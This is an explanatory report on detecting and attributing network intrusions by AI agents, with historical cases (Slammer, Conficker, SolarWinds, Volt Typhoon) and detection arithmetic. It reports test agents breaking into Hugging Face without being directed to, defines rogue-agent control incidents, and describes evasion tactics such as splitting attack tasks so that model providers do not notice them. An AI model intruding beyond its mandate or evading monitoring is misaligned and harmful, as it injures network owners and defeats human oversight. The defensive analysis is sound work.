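# Detecting and attributing an AI system that has broken into other computer networks

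## What has to be noticed, and who is in a position to notice it

Intrusion detection means finding out that someone has entered a computer network without permission. Attribution comes next, and means establishing what carried out the intrusion, who operated it and who is responsible for it. For decades, investigators could assume that a person had either typed the commands or written the program that ran them. That assumption is no longer safe because of AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out actions on computers. The software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its commands is called a harness, and several harnesses for breaking into networks are open source.

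*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports numerous incidents with such harnesses at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. People had started the agents in those cases. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody had given them that target. The worst outcome of this kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its limits and its operators cannot stop or reverse it.

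### The stages of an intrusion and their traces

Nearly every intrusion passes through the same stages, and each leaves traces in telemetry, the records that computers and networks keep of logins, processes, connections and other events. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of intruders' methods called ATT&CK. For corporate networks, the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, roughly the stages and aims of an attack, and 106 types of record in which a defender can look for them. Six stages matter most for what follows.

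The first is entry, when an intruder comes in through a flaw in internet-facing software or with a stolen password. Exploiting a flaw tends to make a program do something outside its normal function. For example, a web server or a data-processing worker starts a command shell or a download tool. Elastic, a security software company, counts such behavior among the most durable signs of an attack by an AI agent. Using a stolen password leaves far less evidence, perhaps only a valid login at an unusual time or from an unusual place.

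The first account seldom gives an intruder much access, so the intruder tries to gain privileges by searching files and settings for more passwords and keys. Telemetry then shows a process reading credentials it has no legitimate reason to read, or an account checking its permissions in a cloud service for the first time. Better credentials allow lateral movement, in which the intruder moves from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Telemetry then shows one access key in use from several addresses, or logins between machines that had never connected before.

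The intruder keeps access by leaving an implant, which is software or hardware secretly placed on a network to collect data or keep access. A software implant has to restart after a reboot, so the intruder registers a new service or scheduled job, or alters the firmware. MITRE's list has a type of record for each of these changes. The implant also needs command and control, the channel by which an intruder sends orders to compromised machines and receives data from them. That channel shows up as connections to unusual destinations, often from a program that appeared on the machine only minutes earlier. Some intruders run it through public services, such as sites for sharing snippets of text, which makes the destination look ordinary. Finally, the intruder's programs pack and encode files and send them out. This traffic differs from what the machine normally sends, and CISA advises defenders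 to look for that difference.

All this depends on the machine keeping records and somebody retaining them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm, describes espionage groups that hide in devices at the edge of the network and in the servers that host virtual machines, because the usual monitoring software does not run there. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, an implant used in this way, the intruders had been inside for 393 days on average. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so their record of the entry would be gone long before anyone looked for it. Other intruders wipe the logs. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split the old heading for evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which is useful to defenders because hiding leaves little evidence, while a security tool that stops reporting is itself a trace.

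### Is there an intruder, is it an AI agent, and who is responsible?

An investigator can answer any one of these questions without knowing the answers to the others. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI stated on July 21 that its own models had driven it.

Lack of permission distinguishes an intrusion from legitimate work more than technique does. Administrators also read credentials, log in to many machines and schedule jobs, so the telemetry from a normal working day contains most of the same events. Someone who knows the organisation has to identify which of them were unauthorised.

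The evidence that an intruder is an AI agent lies in its timing and mistakes. According to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese trade article on Google's investigations of the attack harness ARTEX, one agent produced 27 events in 23 seconds while exploring its permissions in Amazon's cloud. Another wrote a test file to Microsoft's cloud storage and deleted it within about 330 to 400 milliseconds. That speed rules out a person at a keyboard but not an ordinary script. A fixed script does not rewrite itself after an error, but the ARTEX agents did so repeatedly. Some errors suggested that several agents were overwriting one another's work. According to Elastic, Hugging Face's responders also noted repeats of actions that had already succeeded, and skilled steps followed by malformed or pointless commands. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other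 alarms and advises against blocking anything based on them alone.

Whether an AI carried out an intrusion may also be a matter of degree. Google has analysed PROMPTSPY, malware that falls somewhere between a script and an agent because it uses a model to read the state of the system and generate suitable commands. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the Google analyst John Hultquist says that every group now uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, an investigator learns very little from finding that an intruder used AI, and it matters more who, or what, chose the next step.

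Establishing who is responsible is harder still. Criminals and spies use the same harnesses, and may use the same model. Attribution also has levels, from the machine to its operator to the state or company behind the operator, and proof at one level is not proof at the next. There may not be a hostile operator at all. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued a guide to incidents with rogue agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the guide's ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* gives the guide's definition of a "control incident": an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that would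 undermine controls, policies or human oversight. The definition excludes agents that act on malicious instructions planted in their input. An expert at the identity-security firm BeyondTrust, cited in the same article, objects that this distinction is hard to make in practice, because nobody knows at the time what the agent was trying to do; the investigator has only an account, its permissions and a list of actions. The objection seems sound for the first hours of an incident, when somebody has to stop the account before anyone can classify the case.

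### Who can see what

The victim has the most detailed records of processes, files and logins, but only for its own machines, and it often learns of an intrusion from someone else. In the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 52% of organisations first found the evidence themselves, 34% were told by an outside party, and 14% were told by the attacker, usually in a ransom demand. The median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. These medians cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, at organisations that called Mandiant in, so the typical hidden implant may well last longer.

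Network carriers can see which addresses exchange traffic, when, and how much, across many customers at once, but encryption mostly hides the content. Carriers and universities can also run a network telescope, which is a block of unused internet addresses. No legitimate traffic should arrive there, so the operator records whatever does. A program that spreads by trying addresses at random will eventually reach the telescope, but an agent that works from a list of chosen targets may never do so.

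Many victims and many attackers use machines rented from cloud providers. These providers log administrative requests and know who pays for an account, but they do not ordinarily look inside a rented machine. Only model providers see the instructions to the agent and its replies, which are often in plain language. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an AI security firm's analysis of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, explains why even this evidence can mislead. The attackers had split the work into thousands of small tasks, each of which looked to the provider like someone testing their own systems. To the targets, the same activity looked like a busy engineer's routine work. The attack was recognizable only from the sequence of tasks, as coverage widened, access deepened and the agent sorted more and more data.

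Irregular also argues that a capable operator could spread the work over several providers so that no single one could reconstruct it. That is a forecast, and Irregular sells simulations of such campaigns; Anthropic did catch this one in its own logs. But attackers have simpler ways to avoid a provider's notice. If they use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, no provider sees the use. They can also work through a stolen account, in which case the name on the account is that of another victim. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that attackers break into cloud accounts to use the owners' access to models, and that underground shops resell it. In one case, a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about a day.

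Security firms gather telemetry from many customers and can recognise in one network what they have met in another. They also search outside their customers' networks. The same article describes a server that Google's analysts found open on the internet, with a harness that compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it with no human involved. The server also held stolen data and a configuration file with comments in Russian. No victim could have seen any of this from inside its own network, though the language of the comments does little to identify who was responsible. Firms can also observe intruders through honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to be attacked. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoys captured records from ARTEX agents between October 3 and November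 5, 2026, and that researchers scanning the internet counted more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control consoles.

Intelligence services can watch from the attacker's side. They intercept communications abroad and sometimes have access to an adversary's network, where they may learn of an operation before its victims do. They also practise indications and warning, the method of listing observable signs of a threat in advance and watching for them. Disclosing what they find is difficult because publishing the evidence can mean losing the source.

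### Signature detection and anomaly detection

All these observers search their records in broadly two ways. Signature detection compares events with indicators of compromise, which are known traces, such as an address, file or account name, that others can use to find the same intruder. Anomaly detection establishes what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces the idea to a report by James P. Anderson, who proposed to catch an impostor on a stolen account by looking for unusual times, frequency, data volumes and patterns of access. Axelsson groups signatures under "policy detection", where the defender decides beforehand which behaviour is undesirable.

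A signature rarely raises a false alarm and identifies what it has found, but it matches only what somebody has seen before. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, current AI attack harnesses have a model write single-use programs on demand and adjust their tactics to the results. The fingerprint of a file from one victim then matches nothing at the next. Addresses go out of date as quickly if the agent keeps moving its command and control from one public service to another. Signatures of actions still work because, according to CISA, these harnesses change only the speed and scale of intrusions, not the techniques. A web server that starts a command shell is suspicious whoever wrote the code. Elastic therefore favours rules that detect outcomes, such as the reading of credentials, over rules that look for a particular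 tool.

Anomaly detection works better against new code, and it can pick up an intruder that never rests, because bursts of activity that no employee could produce stand out. Google's analysts say the harnesses currently "trade stealth for velocity". Google expects the noise to diminish as the tools improve, and an agent can also work slowly. An agent that runs all night also removes a clue to attribution, since analysts have often inferred a human group's time zone from its working hours.

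Normal behaviour is changing because companies now run their own agents, which read files, call services and issue commands in quick succession. Lebanon24 cites BeyondTrust research in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests, or roughly ten per request. A detector that flags activity for happening at machine speed will also flag these agents.

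### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 1,000,000 machines are under watch and that intruders have compromised 10 of them. A detector catches 99% of compromised machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones. Most people would call that an excellent detector. It yields 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is therefore

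9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. People judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson considered a smaller site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that touched ten records each. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms were genuine. For two thirds of them to be genuine, the rate had to fall to 1 in 100,000, even with a detector that never missed an intrusion. His inputs were plausible assumptions, since nobody had good measurements, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If agents compromised 100 machines instead of 10 in the first example, still only 9% of the alarms would be true. A better catch rate barely helps either, because nearly all the alarms come from healthy machines. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all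 the alarms. He also recognized that making a pattern more general, to catch more variants of an attack, raises the risk of false alarms. Defenders have to make that change when attackers use newly written tools.

One remedy is to monitor places where legitimate activity is rare. A honeypot, or decoy system, has no legitimate users, so its false alarm rate can be very low. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the Irish National Cyber Security Centre expects fast and careless agents to stumble into decoys. However, a honeypot detects only the activity that reaches it.

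Another remedy is to count an alarm only when two detectors respond. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and errs independently of it, about 9.8 true alarms remain (10 × 0.99 × 0.99) and the false ones fall to about 1 (999,990 × 0.001 × 0.001), so roughly nine alarms in ten are genuine.

Multiplying the two false alarm rates is correct only if the detectors' false alarms are independent, meaning that a healthy machine that trips one detector is no more likely than any other to trip the second. This is rarely true in practice. A software update starts unfamiliar processes and also sends traffic to unfamiliar addresses, a new backup system reads thousands of files and then sends them to another machine, and an authorised security test looks just like an attack. Suppose the second detector responds to one in ten of the 1,000 healthy machines that tripped the first, instead of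 one in a thousand. There are then 100 false alarms alongside the 9.8 true ones, and the share of genuine alarms drops from nine in ten to about one in eleven. Signals from separate sources, such as a process record on the machine and a traffic record at the carrier, will usually be less correlated than two rules reading the same log, but a backup job can still set off both. Requiring both detectors to respond also makes evasion easier, because the intruder has to avoid only one of them.

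A second signal takes time to arrive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting does little harm against a spy who stays for months, but in the ARTEX cases that @IT describes, the agents usually needed about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and only 15 minutes in the fastest case. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour. CISA therefore urges organisations to decide in advance who may cut off a system, and to test the measures before they need them.

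## Fast-spreading worms and the sensors that caught them

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone directing each step. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one as an experiment. It copied itself far more often than he had intended, which disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. Researchers measured two later worms, Slammer and Conficker, far more closely. Both tried addresses at random, so their traffic also reached sensors that had nothing to do with their victims.

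### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which a patch had been available for about six months. It was 376 bytes long and fit in one packet of UDP, a protocol in which the sender does not wait for a reply, so an infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection and wait for an answer at each address, and the number of machines it had infected doubled about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute.

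Their fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that the average infected machine sent about 4,000 scans per second in the early phase, and the fastest one they observed sent 26,000. After roughly three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million scans per second across the internet, and its growth slowed because it had clogged the networks it travelled on. It infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Cash machines and an emergency call centre's data terminals failed. Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within the hour, which relieved their networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every susceptible machine was already infected.

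The scan rate predicts the doubling time fairly closely. IPv4, the older and still dominant internet protocol, has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. If N machines are vulnerable and each infected machine sends r random probes per second, it finds r × N / 2^32 new victims per second at the start. With r = 4,000 and N = 75,000, that is about 0.07, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.07, or roughly 10 seconds. The measured doubling time is a little shorter, which would fit a vulnerable population somewhat above 75,000, although the average scan rate is also approximate.

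The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They regarded this as a lower bound, because errors in the worm's random-number generator confined each copy to a limited cycle of addresses, and some cycles included no monitored addresses. Their best record of the early minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where data collection failed about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

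Investigators learned almost nothing about who was responsible for the worm. Nobody claimed it, its code contained no comments or variable names that might reveal the author's native language, and much of the code came from a published exploit. Nobody found the first infected machine, which might have helped investigators trace the release. The sensors could record a machine only when it probed them, which might be some time after it was infected.

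### The formula behind a network telescope

Those sensors were network telescopes, or address ranges that served as such because the worm's traffic was easy to separate from the rest. Suppose a telescope holds a fraction p of all addresses, and an infected machine picks each target at random, independently of the last. One probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p, and n probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the telescope receives at least one is therefore

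P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) calculates n, the number of probes sent, as the probe rate multiplied by the elapsed time. For a telescope with 1/256 of the address space, about 16.8 million addresses, the probability that at least one probe reaches it is P = 1 − (255/256)^n. P reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 / ln(255/256), or about 766 probes. The average Slammer machine sent that many in a fifth of a second. The table applies the formula to smaller telescopes, at roughly Code Red's probe rate and at Slammer's average rate.

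| Share of IPv4 addresses | Probes for a 95% chance | Time at 10 probes per second | Time at 4,000 probes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 766 | 1.3 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 1/16,384 | about 49,000 | 1.4 hours | 12 seconds |
| 1/65,536 | about 196,000 | 5.5 hours | 49 seconds |
| 1/16.8 million | about 50 million | 58 days | 3.5 hours |

The Slammer researchers' monitors covered only 1/16,384 of the address space, but that was more than enough for a worm this fast. The worm's flawed generator meant that a single copy's probes were not independent, but the copies started from different points and together covered the whole space. Slow or brief activity is easier to miss. A machine that sends ten probes and stops has less than a 4% chance of reaching even the largest telescope in the table.

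A single packet is also not enough to identify a worm, because telescopes receive many unrelated packets, such as those from misconfigured machines and replies from victims of denial-of-service attacks whose attackers forged the return address. An analyst needs several packets from one source or, better, many sources suddenly trying the same port (the number that a given service uses).

### Counting Conficker's victims

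The Conficker worm, which used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, appeared on November 20, 2008. For most of that day, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed the network telescope of SRI International, an American research institute, which was barely above the usual level from older worms. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. and had reached 115,000 an hour by 9 the next morning. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, gives these figures.

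Conficker was harder to follow than Slammer because its author meant to keep control of the infected machines. It used little bandwidth, and its second version also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks. A network telescope can't detect infections spread by USB stick, but the worm's command and control left a better trace. Every day each infected machine calculated a list of 250 domain names and tried to reach them for instructions. The author could do the same calculation, register one name from the list and leave new code there.

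Researchers took Conficker apart and reproduced the calculation it used to generate domain names from the date, so they could register the names before the worm's author did. According to Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, they did this to cut infected machines off from their controller and to redirect the machines' calls to servers, called sinkholes, where researchers could study them. *Conficker Sinkhole*, by Zeigast, describes how name servers under the researchers' control directed the worm's calls to a web server. The group initially used six sinkholes. Researchers could see the address of any infected machine that called one, however the worm had reached it.

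The resulting count was about 6 million addresses a year after the outbreak, which the Rendon Group says corresponds to between 5 and 13 million computers. The range is wide because the number of addresses can be lower or higher than the number of computers. A hundred infected office machines that share one address are counted once, while a home computer that keeps getting new addresses from its provider is counted several times.

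Registering the names took money and a lot of cooperation. At first Support Intelligence, a security firm, paid to register about 500 names a day. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, later waived its fees, and most registrars did not charge either. Even so, the working group missed two names in March 2009, and more machines received an update. By then the worm's author had responded with a new version that generated 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or a country's code), with each machine trying 500 of them. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, without using a domain.

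Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale. This is true, because defenders must hold every name while the worm's author needs only one. Counting infected machines takes far fewer names, because a sample is enough. If each machine picks its 500 names at random from the 50,000, a given name has a 1% chance of being among them, and the machine will contact a researcher who holds m names with a probability of about 1 − 0.99^m. By the telescope formula again, about 300 names would be enough for a 95% chance of contact.

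The sinkholes could not clean the machines because Conficker accepted only code that carried its author's cryptographic signature. SecurityWeek reported in 2011 that at least four million addresses were still contacting the sinkholes. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, but the author was still unidentified when the Rendon Group wrote its history. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before running, which led some analysts to suspect that the author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. This is weak evidence, and anyone could have added the check to mislead them.

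### Targets taken from a list

In the telescope formula, p is the chance that a given probe lands in the telescope. It equals the telescope's share of the address space only if the intruder picks addresses at random. An AI agent has easier ways to find victims. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys continuously scan the internet and list which software runs at each address, and criminals trade lists of stolen logins. Every address on an accurate list belongs to a live machine, and the telescope covers only unused addresses. If the agent probes only listed addresses, p = 0, and the telescope's chance of detecting it, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is 0 for any number of probes n. *Scanning the Scanners* makes the same point about human attackers, and adds that scans aimed at particular networks may be much more dangerous to those networks than a sweep of the whole internet.

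The telescopes record the search engines' own scans, but these run constantly and for every customer, so they do not show who later looked up a target. Only the search engine's operator has that record. The telescopes also miss lateral movement, because traffic between two machines in a company's internal network never crosses the public internet.

A real list of addresses will have errors because companies give up addresses and cloud providers reassign them. An agent with an old list may therefore contact a machine that now belongs to a researcher, but it would make only a few such connections, far fewer than those that revealed Conficker.

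### What the sensors recorded in 2025 and 2026

Random scanning continues. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad et al., 2025) examined nearly twenty years of records from a network telescope in Michigan and found about twice as many traffic peaks per year from 2020 onwards as before. In 2024, the port for Telnet, an old remote-login service still found on insecure devices, received about four times as much traffic as any other port. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) cites a ten-year study in which scanning became more automated and concentrated on a few common services.

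The telescopes are shrinking because unused addresses have become valuable. Merit's once covered 1/256 of the address space but has had only about 500,000 addresses since 2018, and the large San Diego telescope is down to 63.56% of its original size. By the formula, a worm must now send about 1,200 probes, instead of 766, to have a 95% chance of reaching the San Diego telescope, a difference that hardly matters with a fast worm. Outages may matter more. The Merit archive lacks 28,549 hourly files, about one hour in six. One cause was traffic spikes that overwhelmed the recording system, so a telescope can fail just when a worm is spreading.

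The greater threat to the method is a change in how scanners choose targets. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, point out that scanners can easily avoid the well-known telescopes and increasingly prefer cloud networks, where the valuable machines are. In April 2025 they placed 336 silent sensors with five cloud providers and compared them with the San Diego telescope and a small, little-known Dutch one. Only 0.60% of the 941,000 scanners appeared in all three. Much of this small overlap is due to differences in size, because a scanner choosing targets at random sends San Diego about 32,000 times as many packets as it sends the cloud sensors. But about 6,800 scanners appeared only in the cloud, and San Diego could hardly have missed them if they had been choosing at random.

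Newer sensors also record more about each attempt. Slammer put its whole attack in its first packet, so a passive telescope received a copy. Most attacks now run over TCP, where the sender sends no attack data until the other side answers, and a passive telescope never answers. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a telescope of about 630 unused addresses that accept connections and store the first data they receive. The researchers searched this data for attacks on React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software that became public on December 3, 2025. They found none before that date and a rapid rise soon after. The scanning machines were spread around the world, but the attack code they sent pointed to a more concentrated set of servers.

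These results suggest which behaviors would still expose a spreading AI agent. If it does its own scanning, the telescopes will pick it up. If it uses one flaw repeatedly, its requests must trigger the same fault each time, even when it writes new code for every victim, so a signature for the flaw can match them all. Somebody has to know about the flaw first, but they can then search stored traffic for earlier attacks. If the agent's copies report to a common domain, a carrier or a sinkhole can count them, as with Conficker. This last method doesn't work on the agents described earlier that take orders through public text-sharing sites. Nobody can seize a domain that millions of people use legitimately, so the company that runs the site would have to count the copies.

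These signs disappear if the program stops sending traffic. Moore and colleagues warned in their Slammer study that a more sophisticated worm might stop scanning once it had infected every susceptible machine and stay dormant on more than 75,000 computers for later use. They thought that if Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

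## Hidden implants of foreign intelligence services and how they were found

Intelligence services already do what worried the Slammer researchers: they keep software hidden on other people's machines for months or years. They choose their targets, and their implants send little traffic, so the sensors that count worms rarely record them. Some of the people who found the implants described here instead worked for a victim or a network carrier. Others were spies who had broken into the same machines or into the intruders' own network.

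### SolarWinds and the second phone

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors the networks of large organisations. In 2020 intruders hid an implant, later named SUNBURST, in Orion's updates, and customers, including the security company FireEye, installed it. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, describes the alert that led to the intruders' discovery. In late November, someone had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. Employees often do this themselves when a popular new phone comes out, so most such alerts are presumably harmless. FireEye's staff investigated and established that the employee had not registered a new device. Their check served as the second detector in the earlier arithmetic, and it was very independent of the first because it drew on the employee's own knowledge, which was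 not in any log.

After the alert, FireEye knew that someone had entered but still had to find out how. Mandia told a hearing in February 2021, printed as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022), that almost 100 people worked on the question for thousands of hours. When they had exhausted every other lead, the earliest trace they had was on a SolarWinds server. They translated the Orion software from machine code back into assembly language, which a specialist can read. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and the analysts had to examine more than a million lines of code. They found the implant, told SolarWinds on December 12 and published indicators of compromise the next day. FireEye also found a condition in the code that made SUNBURST shut down, and triggered it with help from Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy. The shutdown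 did not remove intruders already established in a network.

The intruders changed SolarWinds' build process, the automated step that turns source code into a finished product, but not the source code itself, so a programmer reviewing the source would have found nothing wrong. They tested this with harmless code in October 2019, and SolarWinds then shipped the real implant in versions released between March and June 2020. Inside a victim's network, they first stole the keys and tokens that prove a user's identity, then logged in as employees do. Mandia said this was especially hard to notice during the pandemic, when everyone was working from home. They also kept their visits short. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes him as saying they were active for three hours one day and then a week would go by.

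More than 17,000 organisations received the implant, but by the government's count at the time, the intruders went further at only about 100 of them. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* puts nine US government agencies among the victims. Mandia's statement says that the breached organisations had no idea until law enforcement or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them. Microsoft could see the attack on its customers only once the intruders reached its cloud services. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) reports that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, learned of the breach from FireEye when Mandia went to the agency's headquarters just before Thanksgiving. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, wondered whether the breach would still be unknown if FireEye had not found it and chosen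 to announce it.

FireEye compared the traces with its catalogue from 17 years of investigations and concluded that a state was responsible. The intruders had targeted particular people and documents, as if working from a list of what to collect, and had combined methods that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service and none pointed elsewhere. Microsoft also estimated from the amount of engineering involved that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation.

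### Volt Typhoon and the use of built-in tools

Unlike the intruders FireEye investigated, Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that breaks into American utilities and communications companies, often installs no program of its own. Instead, it logs in with valid accounts and uses the administration tools already on the victim's machines, a practice called "living off the land", so scanning for the signatures of malicious files does not detect it.

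The main official account of the group is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory written with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. According to the copy published by the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), the intruders had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, about a twentieth of that time. The NSA says the intruders were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a major crisis. Intruders who are waiting for a crisis have little data to send out, so a search for unusual outgoing traffic may find nothing.

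On the same day, CISA (2024) announced the agencies' separate guidance on recognising the misuse of built-in tools. An administrator and an intruder can run the same command, so analysts have to examine who used a tool, from where and for what. For example, an administrator may copy the database that holds a Windows network's password hashes to back it up, while an intruder copies it to crack the passwords elsewhere. The copy becomes suspicious if the account has never made one before, or if the file ends up in a folder that no backup system uses. Such comparisons need a long record of normal use, and CISA tells operators to turn on application, access and security logs and store them centrally. Central storage also makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to erase the evidence.

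US officials have hunted Volt Typhoon for nearly three years but have not removed it. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* covers the 2026 annual report of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems. Dragos found that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025, and suggested that many of the breaches may never be discovered.

One reason is that the group hides where it connects from. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners warned that most hacking groups linked to China now connect through "covert networks" made up mainly of hijacked home and small-office routers. An address can therefore belong to an innocent household, and because several groups may share one network, it may not identify which group used it. The agencies also warned of "IOC extinction", in which indicators of compromise disappear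 as quickly as defenders discover them (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

In October 2026 Lumen, an American network carrier, described a relay network used by Volt Typhoon that its researchers had been following since late 2023. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) explains that an operator starts from a rented server outside the United States and passes through a chain of hijacked devices. In the early chains, the group used each router for one session and then restored it to its original state. Lumen's lead researcher said that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). By the time a victim reports the last address in the chain, that address is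 probably useless to anyone else.

The group also reduced the traces it left on its victims' networks. It attacked the systems from which a company manages its other machines, often through zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Control of such a system gives access to everything it manages, so the intruders did not need to move laterally from machine to machine. They ran some tools only in memory and in several cases erased or altered logs. The victims therefore had poor evidence, but a carrier could look for connections between the relays. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, though its lead researcher cautioned that its observations are not a full count.

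Investigators have had more success with the companies that supply such operations. On August 26, 2026, US authorities seized three internet domains belonging to a group they call QTFY. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that attackers had used all three in September 2024 against targets including three national laboratories. In its affidavit, the FBI based its attribution on who paid the group and who belonged to it. According to The Whistler's *US Accuses China-Linked Hackers Of Breaching Federal, Military Networks* (2026), the group worked for a private company in Nanjing that received payments from China's Ministry of State Security, and its members included former soldiers. This evidence shows more about who was responsible than an address or a piece of code does, but the FBI had been investigating since at least 2019,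 years before the seizure. In October the agencies named another Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, which ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* describes as building tools, hosting infrastructure and breaking into networks itself.

### Territorial Dispute, the NSA's search for other spies

An intelligence service that breaks into a foreign ministry's computer may find that another service has already done so. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including scripts for this situation. Researchers at CrySyS Lab, a security laboratory in Budapest, worked out what the scripts did, and The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) reports their findings along with accounts from former intelligence officials.

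The NSA team that wrote the scripts was called Territorial Dispute. Officials said the agency set it up after hackers, believed to be Chinese, stole designs for a fighter aircraft from defence contractors in 2007. The team was first meant to detect such thefts as they happened. The scripts later also protected the NSA's own operations, because another intruder on the same machine could copy the agency's tools, and a careless one could trigger an investigation that exposed everyone. Operators ran the scripts on machines they had entered. According to SecurityWeek, the scripts looked for particular files, entries in the Windows settings database and other known traces. If they found a match, the operator saw an instruction, such as to pull back or get help at once.

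By 2013 the list covered at least 45 operations. It had only two to five signs for most of them, whereas outside researchers often collect dozens or even hundreds for one group. An official said that the team looked for the two or three signs that would be conclusive. The choice of machines probably helped as well, because espionage malware is common on valuable computers, though rare on ordinary ones. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky found malware from six espionage groups on one machine at a research institute in the Middle East. When espionage malware is that common, the base-rate problem largely disappears and a short list of signatures can work well.

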